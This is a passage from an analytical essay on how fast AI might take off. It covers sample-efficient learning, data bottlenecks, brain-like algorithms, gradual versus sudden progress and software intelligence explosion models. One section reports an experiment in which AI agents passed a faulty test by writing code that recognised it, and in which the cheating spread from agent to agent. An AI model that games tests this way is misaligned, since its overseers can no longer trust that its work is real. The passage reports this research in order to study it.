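Greenblatt himself raised a more important caveat. Learning efficiently might take much more computing power for each piece of experience, in which case Patel's superintelligence might not arrive so quickly. EfficientZero V2, for example, learned Atari games from little play by doing a lot of computation on what it had. If learning as efficiently as a person took 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain uses, the run of 10²⁷ operations would be enough for about three lifetimes of learning, and the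 run of 10²⁶ would be enough for about a third of a lifetime.

A training run with enough computing power for 3,000 lifetimes of learning also needs 3,000 lifetimes of data. There is enough text, since the leading models already train on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood. But nobody has recorded 100,000 years of people running hospitals or negotiating contracts, along with how each decision turned out, so an AI has to gather whatever experience is missing.

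Kokotajlo argues that a group of AIs could gather the data they need quickly even if each one were a slow learner. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a collective of AIs that works like a corporation inside a corporation. The collective studies records of its work, talks to customers and notices that it lacks some skill. It then does the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work to build practice tasks, trains on them and updates every copy. The collective might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but it has tens of thousands of copies to collect that data.

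Suppose a person needs a year to learn a job, and the collective needs 1,000 times as much experience, or 1,000 years. With 20,000 copies, it gathers that in about 18 days. However, the time depends heavily on how inefficient the learning is. If the collective needed 50,000 times as much experience as a person, which is the ratio for text, the same copies would need two and a half years.

The calculation also treats all experience as interchangeable. Twenty thousand copies that each spend 18 days in a job get a lot of experience of starting a job, but none of them sees how a year-long project ends.

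### What more copies cannot speed up

Kokotajlo himself notes that the collective couldn't learn to win wars this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Other kinds of experience are plentiful but slow to gather. A company can run a thousand one-year trials at once, but it still has to wait a year for the results.

Time matters even more when one trial has to wait for the result of another. Suppose a project needs *n* trials that each last a time *τ*, and that *d* is the length of the longest chain in which each trial depends on the one before it. With *k* copies running one trial each, the project takes at least

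*τ* × max(*n*/*k*, *d*).

For example, a project might need 1,000 trials of a week each, with at most ten that have to run one after another. Running one trial at a time, a single researcher would need about 19 years. A hundred copies could finish in ten weeks, and a million copies would also need ten weeks.

Copies of an AI can sometimes avoid waiting for results by running every trial that might be useful next, but this quickly becomes impractical. If each trial has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next trial, running three rounds at once takes 111 trials, and running ten takes more than a billion. A better way to save time is to need fewer rounds. An AI with a good theory could rule out most trials without running them, as a chemist can with reactions.

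A 2026 chemistry project shows that planning and experiments can run at very different speeds. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish startup, asked AI models to choose a promising research direction. The models proposed a way to form bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. They planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and Molecule.one's robotic laboratory carried them out. Most reactions failed at first. Chemists noticed that some starting materials were incompatible and helped the models correct the conditions.

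The project took 31 days and produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. That is fast for chemistry. But planning the 384 experiments took only half an hour, so a model that planned them instantly would barely have shortened the project. It could have saved days only by predicting which materials would not work together.

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined data on how scientists use AI with a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

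In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Gamble (2026), Codreanu discussed the results. Forty-four percent of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. Among researchers who saved time with AI, nearly half spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. In laboratory sciences, verifying a prediction often requires doing the experiment.

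The survey recorded people's impressions of their own work and didn't measure whether the waiting hypotheses were any good. A backlog can also be useful if AI helps scientists choose from it. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in ten is true. If AI doubles the supply to 20 hypotheses a month, the laboratory still makes only one discovery, and ten hypotheses join the backlog. If AI can also rule out ten false ones, the laboratory makes two discoveries from the same ten experiments.

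But better selection can increase discoveries only until every experiment succeeds, which would give the laboratory ten discoveries a month. More ideas would then add nothing unless the laboratory could run more experiments or learn more from each one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, raises the same problem and names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

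Research on computers has far fewer of these delays. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and explored how much AI could speed up discovery. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical could raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. The report presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

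Even a little physical work can limit how much AI speeds up research. If physical steps take 6 percent of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project becomes at most about 17 times faster. At 16 times its present output, a field would produce in six months what now takes eight years. That would meet the second step of the argument for fast takeoff, which requires years of progress to fit into months, but only fields that need few physical experiments could move that fast.

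### Does the data exist before AI goes to work?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI cannot become superintelligent at most kinds of work inside a data centre, because the data it would need to practise on does not exist yet. Some forecasters, by contrast, expect AI to become superintelligent there before it goes out into the world. The internet is full of job descriptions and advice about jobs, but it rarely records the steps someone took and the results. Programming is the main exception, because a program is itself text.

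Reed compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games. A language model trained on a lot of advice about the card game Dominion can write convincing advice of its own, but that doesn't make it good at winning. He asks how well AI could program if the internet had never existed. He thinks most jobs similarly lack training data, and that better sample efficiency would not help because even an excellent learner needs some examples.

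Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute. An AI that has never seen a job done can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product at a given price, because they haven't decided yet. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge no central planner has.

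Reed's weakest step is his answer to continual learning. A new employee also starts with no data about her company, yet learns the job within months. Researchers in a data centre might build an AI that learns as well as she does and then send it out to work. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a realistic and varied set of problems to test them on, which he says evolution had.

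Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses evolution to argue the opposite. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet people use it to do string theory. A network that has learned chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. A company could develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as computer games and accounting software, and keep improving it until it worked on all of them.

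Forethought therefore expects AI to automate AI research first, in a software intelligence explosion that produces a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm. Companies would then collect data from the rest of the economy. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

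The examples of transfer are good evidence that an algorithm can work outside the area people designed it for, but weaker evidence that it will learn efficiently there, because a Transformer needs a lot of new data for each new use. Forethought itself is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency. It expects some combination of other approaches to succeed, such as better learning within a model's context or practice material that AI generates from a few real examples.

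Feedback may be harder to transfer than the subject matter. In a data centre, a program can usually check whether an answer is right. In many jobs the result comes late, or the customer is wrong about it, as when Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked a model for work it had not done. Researchers can simulate unreliable customers, but only in ways that someone has thought of, so Reed is probably right that a learning algorithm needs some testing on real work. Forethought's plan includes some real tasks, though, and a modest number of trial deployments might be enough.

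Three hundred years of experience recorded in four-month pieces would show one architect drawing plans and another inspecting a finished building, but would not follow a single building from the first sketch to the first leak. Company files could connect some decisions with their results, but the AI would have to wait to see the results of the others.

Recordings of people also teach an AI mainly what people can do. Forethought calls the best data obtainable from human experts and their work the "human-quality ceiling", and agrees that progress will be harder above it. To go further, the AI would have to produce better examples than any expert has, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer or by practising where a computer can check the result. An AI learning to run a hospital better than anyone has would eventually have to try new ways of running one and see how the patients did.

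The same shortage could affect AI research itself. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people wrote. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a model with poor sample efficiency could not learn enough from a write-up or two. AI could write the material itself, but this would take computing power. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time a software intelligence explosion took.

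Some companies might also refuse to share their data. A firm that competes on what it knows has little reason to teach an AI that its competitors can use, and AI sellers currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay more for the data than it is worth to its owner, or train a private AI that works only for that firm. The firm is more likely to accept a private AI, but this gives up much of the advantage of pooling, because each AI would learn from only one company. Some skills are also so specific that the AI would have to follow the one person who has them, and more cameras elsewhere wouldn't make that faster.

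Reed and Forethought agree more than their conclusions suggest. Reed accepts that an AI company could build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and very expensive. His argument suggests that an AI probably couldn't master most jobs before leaving the data centre, though it doesn't show that learning them afterwards would take years. Forethought makes a good case that an efficient learner could pick up jobs within months when their results are quick and visible, but the case is much weaker for work whose results take years to appear.

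### Pooling mistakes

Copies that share what they learn can also share bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating. An agent could do this, for example, by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

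In Vaid's experiment, only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read their teammates' previous submissions and see whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code, so they had picked up the idea of cheating rather than just copying text.

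Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats copied the approach. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Among the others, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

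The setting made cheating unusually attractive, because no honest program could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every experiment used the same kind of programming task. Cheating also depended on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the large networks, where 30 percent of agents were cheating by the fourth round without warnings and 12 percent with them.

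No agent's weights changed during these experiments, so the results don't show what would happen if a central model trained on the shared record. In one test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record. Of these, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, so most of the increase disappeared. Training on full records might preserve more of the bad habit, along with more of the useful lessons. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last.

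At the scale Patel imagines, even rare mistakes would happen often. If a million copies each did 100 tasks a day and one task in a million taught a harmful shortcut, the pool would receive 100 of these lessons a day. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which should catch most shortcuts in programming. When the faults of a treatment or an investment take years to appear, a company can either hold the lesson back until the results are in or let a million copies act on it before anyone knows whether it is true.

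## If learning never levelled off, would takeoff be fast?

A learner that never levels off can still take centuries to become ten times as able. The time it needs depends partly on whether greater ability speeds up further improvement or slows it down. A simple equation covers both cases:

rate of improvement = *k* × (ability)^*p*.

This is the equation from Forethought's essay on intelligence explosions, with the exponent written as *p*. The constant *k* sets the initial pace. If *k* is 1 per year and ability starts at 1, successive tenfold gains take the following times.

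| *p* | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 333 years | 333,000 years | 333 million years |
| 0 | 9 years | 90 years | 900 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 5 months | 7 weeks |

All four learners improve forever without a ceiling. When *p* is 1.5, ability reaches infinity after two years, so the equation must stop being true before then.

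The starting pace matters as well as the exponent. If *k* were 1,000 per year, all the times in the table would be a thousand times shorter. The learner with *p* = −2 would make its first tenfold gain in four months, then take 333 years to make the second. If superintelligence were only ten times human level, this learner would produce a fast takeoff despite steeply diminishing returns.

A learner with a ceiling can be fast too. Suppose its ability starts at 1 and doubles every week at first, but growth slows as ability approaches 1,000:

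weekly rate of improvement = 0.693 × ability × (1 − ability/1,000).

This learner never reaches 1,000, but it passes 500 in about ten weeks, 900 in 13 and 999 in 20. A ceiling prevents a fast takeoff only if it is below superintelligence. With *k* at 1 per year, the learner with *p* at −2 would need almost 42 million years to reach 500.

### What the exponent means for a learner

A more able learner may get through more lessons in a day, but it has usually learned the easy things already, so each lesson may add less. The exponent *p* combines these two effects. Suppose that whenever a medical AI's ability doubles, it works through cases twice as fast but learns a quarter as much from each one. Its rate of improvement halves with every doubling, so *p* is −1. If it learned half as much from each case, the effects would cancel and *p* would be 0. If it learned as much from each case as before,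 *p* would be 1.

For *p* to be above 1, greater ability would have to make lessons both quicker and more informative. That can happen for a while. A child who learns to read can then learn from books, and a scientist with a good theory can choose experiments that settle more questions. But if the AI has to wait for patients to recover, greater ability doesn't get it more results per day, so it can learn faster only by learning more from each result.

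The exponent can also change as the learner improves, for example when it escapes a plateau by finding a new method. A high exponent over a few months is therefore weak evidence about the next few years.

### Why the unit of ability matters

Whether improvement is speeding up also depends on the measure. Between its third and 21st days of training, the Go program AlphaGo Zero gained an average of about 60 Elo points a day. In points, that is steady growth, with *p* at about 0. But each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. AlphaGo Zero's odds against the version that beat Lee Sedol rose from about even to about 630 to one over that period. That is exponential growth of about 40 percent a day, with *p* at 1.

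The improvement took 18 days whichever unit we use to measure it. Similarly, the time from human level to superintelligence is the same in any unit, as long as everyone agrees on what counts as each. We can therefore infer little about takeoff from a forecast of "exponential improvement" until the forecaster specifies the measure and how far away superintelligence is on it.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an online essay, argues that small differences in intelligence near the top can have enormous effects on results. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, explained the jittering of particles in water and introduced special relativity. The essay points out that Einstein's brain didn't need three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's. An AI whose intelligence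 rose steadily might start making discoveries much faster once it passed the best physicists.

One commenter objected that Einstein's results depended on being ahead of everyone else. A physicist who is slightly better than all the others gets to the available discoveries first, so those discoveries are evidence of rank more than absolute ability. This is a good reason not to infer a leap in intelligence from a leap in results. But an AI that moved slightly ahead of everyone might still produce a leap in results. Another commenter suggested that evolution had never tuned human brains for abstract physics, so small changes could help a lot. Developers already tune AI for abstract work, which may leave fewer easy gains of that kind.

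### A brain in a box in a basement

The equation doesn't determine which exponent a real AI would have. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues in detail that the right learning algorithm would go from human level to superintelligence very quickly. Byrnes thought that language models would never become superintelligent, and that someone would eventually discover a different algorithm that works more like the brain. He guessed that this would take "probably 5 to 25 years", so it would happen between 2030 and 2050.

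Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and no simulation based on these theories can do what a cortex does.

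One commenter doubted that the missing algorithm is so different from today's, and quoted Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and AI, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several newer network designs also perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better, which might mean that there is no far better algorithm to find. Another commenter replied that these designs may have the same limit because they take the same general approach.

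Byrnes expects an AI with the right algorithm to learn new work without anyone developing a special version for each job. A person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without any redesign of her brain. Byrnes thinks most people who expect AI to transform the economy still imagine that each new kind of work will need its own research project, carried out by AIs.

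Byrnes also expects training to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language models in 2022. Since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 2 × 10²², or about a fifteenth of Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI, though his estimate is near the optimistic end.

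Byrnes's boldest estimate in the essay is that 0 to 30 person-years of research would take the new kind of AI from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. By "seemingly irrelevant" he means that it can't yet do anything impressive that language models can't. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Byrnes contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years, so AIs have to do most of the research.

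Byrnes explains the difference with Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. In *AI 2027*, takeoff is fast because AI researchers supply rapidly growing effort. In Byrnes's account, the difficulty is low, so takeoff would be sharp even if the effort stayed the same. Recursive self-improvement could shorten takeoff further, but he thinks the AI would be close to superintelligence by the time it could do excellent AI research.

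Byrnes expects this stage to last two years at most. At the other extreme, a single training run could pass both thresholds within a week. He thinks training an AI from random connections to adult level might take a couple of weeks, because it would run faster than a brain and learn from many experiences in parallel. To fit 20 years of growing up into two weeks, it would have to learn about 500 times as fast as a person. This is plausible for reading, mathematics and simulated worlds, but an AI can't gather experience of year-long projects that fast unless someone has already recorded it.

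The resulting AI wouldn't know everything. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency, a subject its training hadn't covered. It would spend a day reading and experimenting, which at its speed would be like months or years for a person, and end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

### Why it might not stop at human level

A learner could match people and then level off, just as Nim the chimpanzee levelled off far below them. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely because the AI he has in mind would have no human examples to copy, as language models do. Imitation helps a language model improve quickly at first, but it helps less beyond what people know. An AI working things out for itself would improve more slowly at first, but by the time it understood the world as well as people do, it would already have the ability it needed to keep learning.

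His main comparison is with AlphaZero. Building a program that could teach itself to play as well as a skilled person was hard, but making it far better than any person then took little more than further training. He also points to deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar without learning one from adults. The chimpanzee Nim never acquired a language with grammar, even with teachers.

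Byrnes's argument is more convincing about an AI's ability to learn than about how quickly the AI would use that ability in areas where results come slowly, because few activities allow as much practice as Go.

He also lists advantages an AI could have over a person even if both used the same basic algorithm. It could have more neurons, run faster, care more about ideas than about status, copy itself, and merge what the copies learned. By early 2026, Byrnes was arguing that a million cooperating human-level AIs, each running 100 times as fast as a person, would already amount to superintelligence.

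Those advantages come mostly from computing power, so they don't require learning that never levels off. Training the first human-level AI might be cheap, but the takeoff Byrnes describes would need far more hardware than fits in a basement. If one graphics card can run one AI at human speed, running a million AIs at 100 times that speed would take the equivalent of about 100 million cards. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-speed AIs, but a small team would have to obtain a large share of those chips.

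Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress above human level to name the obstacle that would cause it. The obstacle would have to let the AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of one. Researchers stuck on a detail could also look for the answer in some 100,000 existing papers about how the brain works.

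### Would the first versions work badly?

In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt suggested that inefficiency would be the obstacle to a fast takeoff. The first AI to use the new algorithm might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain to match the best human experts, while already being better than people at some tasks. Closing that gap would take time. A company with a huge data centre could train a less efficient version before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and Greenblatt expected this version to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year earlier.

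He also argued that a simple idea can take a long time to make work. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet developing them took many years of research. Programs also took many years to go from amateur to champion level at chess and Go.

Greenblatt estimated how much extra computing power an AI might need to get past the best people. He measured ability in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ. He placed a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimated that crossing this gap of 5.5 would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. But he expected AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computing power once it matched the best people. At that rate, the same gap would take about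 38,000 times as much.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an increase of 30 to 300 times would take about one and a half to two and a half years, and an increase of 38,000 times would take more than four and a half. Greenblatt could imagine each tenfold increase bringing 4 to 6 standard deviations of improvement, in which case AI would pass the best people within months or even weeks. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much each tenfold increase improves AI, which nobody has measured for the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind.

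In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to the essay replying to Greenblatt's doubts about efficiency. He argued that language models had become more efficient over many years partly because they depend heavily on data and computing power, and that a brain-like AI would not need the same long series of improvements. That may be true, but researchers would first have to find an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and the first one that works might be less efficient.

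Another commenter thought that the brain might rely on something like 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation probably helped on its own. Researchers who had found only some of them might build an AI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and could need years to find the rest. If they found one every six months and each added a twentieth of the final ability, the AI would improve visibly for ten years. If the AI barely worked until it had all 20, almost all of the improvement would come at the end of those ten years, when they found the last one.

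How the brain evolved doesn't settle which of these would happen. A third commenter compared reverse-engineering the brain to copying a modern steam engine part by part. Engineers developed the engine gradually, and every earlier version worked, but a copy may not run until its last part is in place. Byrnes replied that an AI without an essential part wouldn't do anything impressive either, so most of the work would come before anyone paid attention.

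Greenblatt also expected developers to combine the new algorithm with existing methods. Even if brains don't learn by imitating vast amounts of text, an AI with a brain-like algorithm could probably benefit from doing so, which would make a half-finished version useful sooner. Byrnes doubted that this would help, because a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks about it, and a reflex to repeat it might hinder her learning. But developers could avoid building in such a reflex and instead have a language model write lessons for the new AI, answer its questions or do the parts of a job it was bad at. Combining the two therefore seems more likely to help than Byrnes thought.

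In mid-2025, Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the pure form of the basement scenario. In his version, a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 percent chance to a less extreme jump, in which at least two years' worth of progress arrives at once before AI can fully automate AI research.

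### Christiano's case for gradual arrival

Greenblatt's objections are a case of a more general argument in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano argues that before a very powerful AI arrives, a slightly worse one will probably have already transformed the world. For a new learning algorithm, this means that before an AI learns a job as well as people do, another will learn it half as well, and companies will put that one to work.

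Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this side of the debate back to the economist Robin Hanson. Its best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who expected a much more sudden change. Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it in 2021. They disagreed mainly about whether weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived.

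The main biological argument for a sudden jump is that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but can do far more. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology. If it had been, they might have become much better at it, and the step to humans would have looked smaller. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find most of the useful intermediate versions.

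That answer works only if developers can tell when they are getting closer. A half-finished algorithm that does nothing useful gives them little evidence of progress. Good language models could make this problem worse, because customers won't buy a new kind of AI until it does something language models can't. The better language models get, the longer developers could work on a new algorithm without attracting attention. But better language models also leave less for the new algorithm to add, so it might arrive suddenly and still change less than Byrnes expects.

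Byrnes concedes that history mostly supports Christiano, because technologies that could make a lot of money rarely go undiscovered for years and then bring huge new abilities all at once. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Greenblatt adds that the gradual view implied large investments in AI before superintelligence, while the sudden view implied almost nothing about them. Since those investments have now happened, he thinks the odds in favour of the gradual view should roughly double. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give the sudden view about a one-in-three chance.

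Gradual progress can still be fast. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The model has no sudden jumps, but its last stage is close to a fast takeoff.

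### Partial solutions and rival companies

Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the text it is given. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but developers were still improving it five years later.

Partial solutions would slow a takeoff, but the copying Patel expects among rivals wouldn't. If three companies have the same learning algorithm, none of them is likely to get far ahead, but all three may improve as quickly as one would have alone. They may even improve faster, since each can build on what the others discover. Patel's evidence is mostly about which company leads. He observed that earlier advantages that companies had expected to be self-reinforcing, such as data from users' chats, had done little to reduce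 competition.

By August 2026, Patel had become less confident that rivals would keep up. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argued that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. He predicted that the best model will attract the most demanding work, and that feedback from that work will improve it further. He also expected customers to hesitate to switch, because leaving would be like firing an employee who has spent months getting to know the organisation.

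A rival can copy an algorithm more easily than the lessons learned from millions of customers. In the growth equation, feedback from more customers would raise *p* for the leading company, while the diminishing returns that Patel expects from additional copies would lower it. His newer essay doesn't measure either effect, so it supports expecting a larger lead but not necessarily a faster takeoff.

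Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release a model of that kind to the public until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, the company would have lost four months of lessons by waiting. A company that releases early versions to collect lessons also shows everyone what those versions can do, which makes the unnoticed takeoff Byrnes describes less likely.

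### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes argued that the failure to find a much better algorithm so far doesn't show that none exists, because a problem can stay unsolved for a long time even if its solution turns out to be simple. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had remained unproved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize.

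On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day.

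The proof is consistent with Byrnes's narrow point, since the problem did stay unsolved for 167 years. It doesn't yet support his hope that such solutions are simple in hindsight, although mathematicians may find a much shorter version. It is harder to reconcile with his view of language models in June 2025, when he expected them to remain research tools, like programming software and search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Claude therefore did much more than a search engine does, though it didn't work alone.

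By early 2026, Byrnes had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, since they could keep improving in some ways and still lack other abilities. He still claimed that they can't keep building new ideas on top of new ideas for years, as human societies do. He predicted that millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new human data, wouldn't develop a science of their own.

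Claude's six weeks of work on one problem can't test that prediction directly, but it matters whether Claude invented new concepts. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) describes this as an open question. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had used many ideas that people had already toyed with. The new proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

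Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Byrnes's test for a truly general AI was whether it could start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence that an AI could do that.

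OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on October 6, about six weeks before the full proof. This order fits Christiano's view that a weaker version comes first, but six weeks gave mathematicians very little time to prepare.

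## Would a fast takeoff come from learning in the world or from AI doing AI research?

In Byrnes's explanation of a fast takeoff, a single breakthrough produces the right learning algorithm, and an AI then becomes superintelligent mostly by using it. In the rival explanation, AI systems take over the search for better algorithms, and each new system is better at the search than the one before. This is called a software intelligence explosion if progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips.

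### How AI research could speed itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an AI that can do every task in AI software research and then describes a cycle.

1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years perhaps millions.
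2. The copies look for better network designs, training methods and data.
3. What they find lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. This larger or better workforce makes the next discoveries.

The cycle might start slowly. If the first such AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects this thinking time to fall soon afterwards.

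The cycle then speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Forethought illustrates this with one AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the workforce doubles each time while the number of papers needed triples.

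Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so the pattern must break down before then.

Forethought uses the letter *r* for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it. The time per doubling is therefore multiplied by

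2^(1/*r*) / 2,

which is below 1 whenever *r* is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First 32-fold gain | Next 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes twice as long | 2.5 years | 81 years |
| 0.7 | takes 35 percent longer | 10 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 | takes 29 percent less time | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |

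In the growth equation for learners, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so these rows range from steady growth (*p* = 0) to explosive growth (*p* = 1.5).

An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. With *r* at 0.7, software still improves about 32-fold in ten months, which Forethought compares to a year of present progress from software and hardware together. If superintelligence required no more improvement than that after AI first fully automated research, AI could reach it quickly despite the slowdown.

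It is less clear what a 32-fold improvement would amount to. In the example with papers, doubling the software gives a company twice as many AI researchers, but they are no smarter than before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this kind of growth as an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. It still treats models of this growth as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also try to make their successors smarter.

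### Is *r* above 1?

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median improvement of 28 percent a year on problems with large amounts of data. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, so *r* is about 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this estimate.

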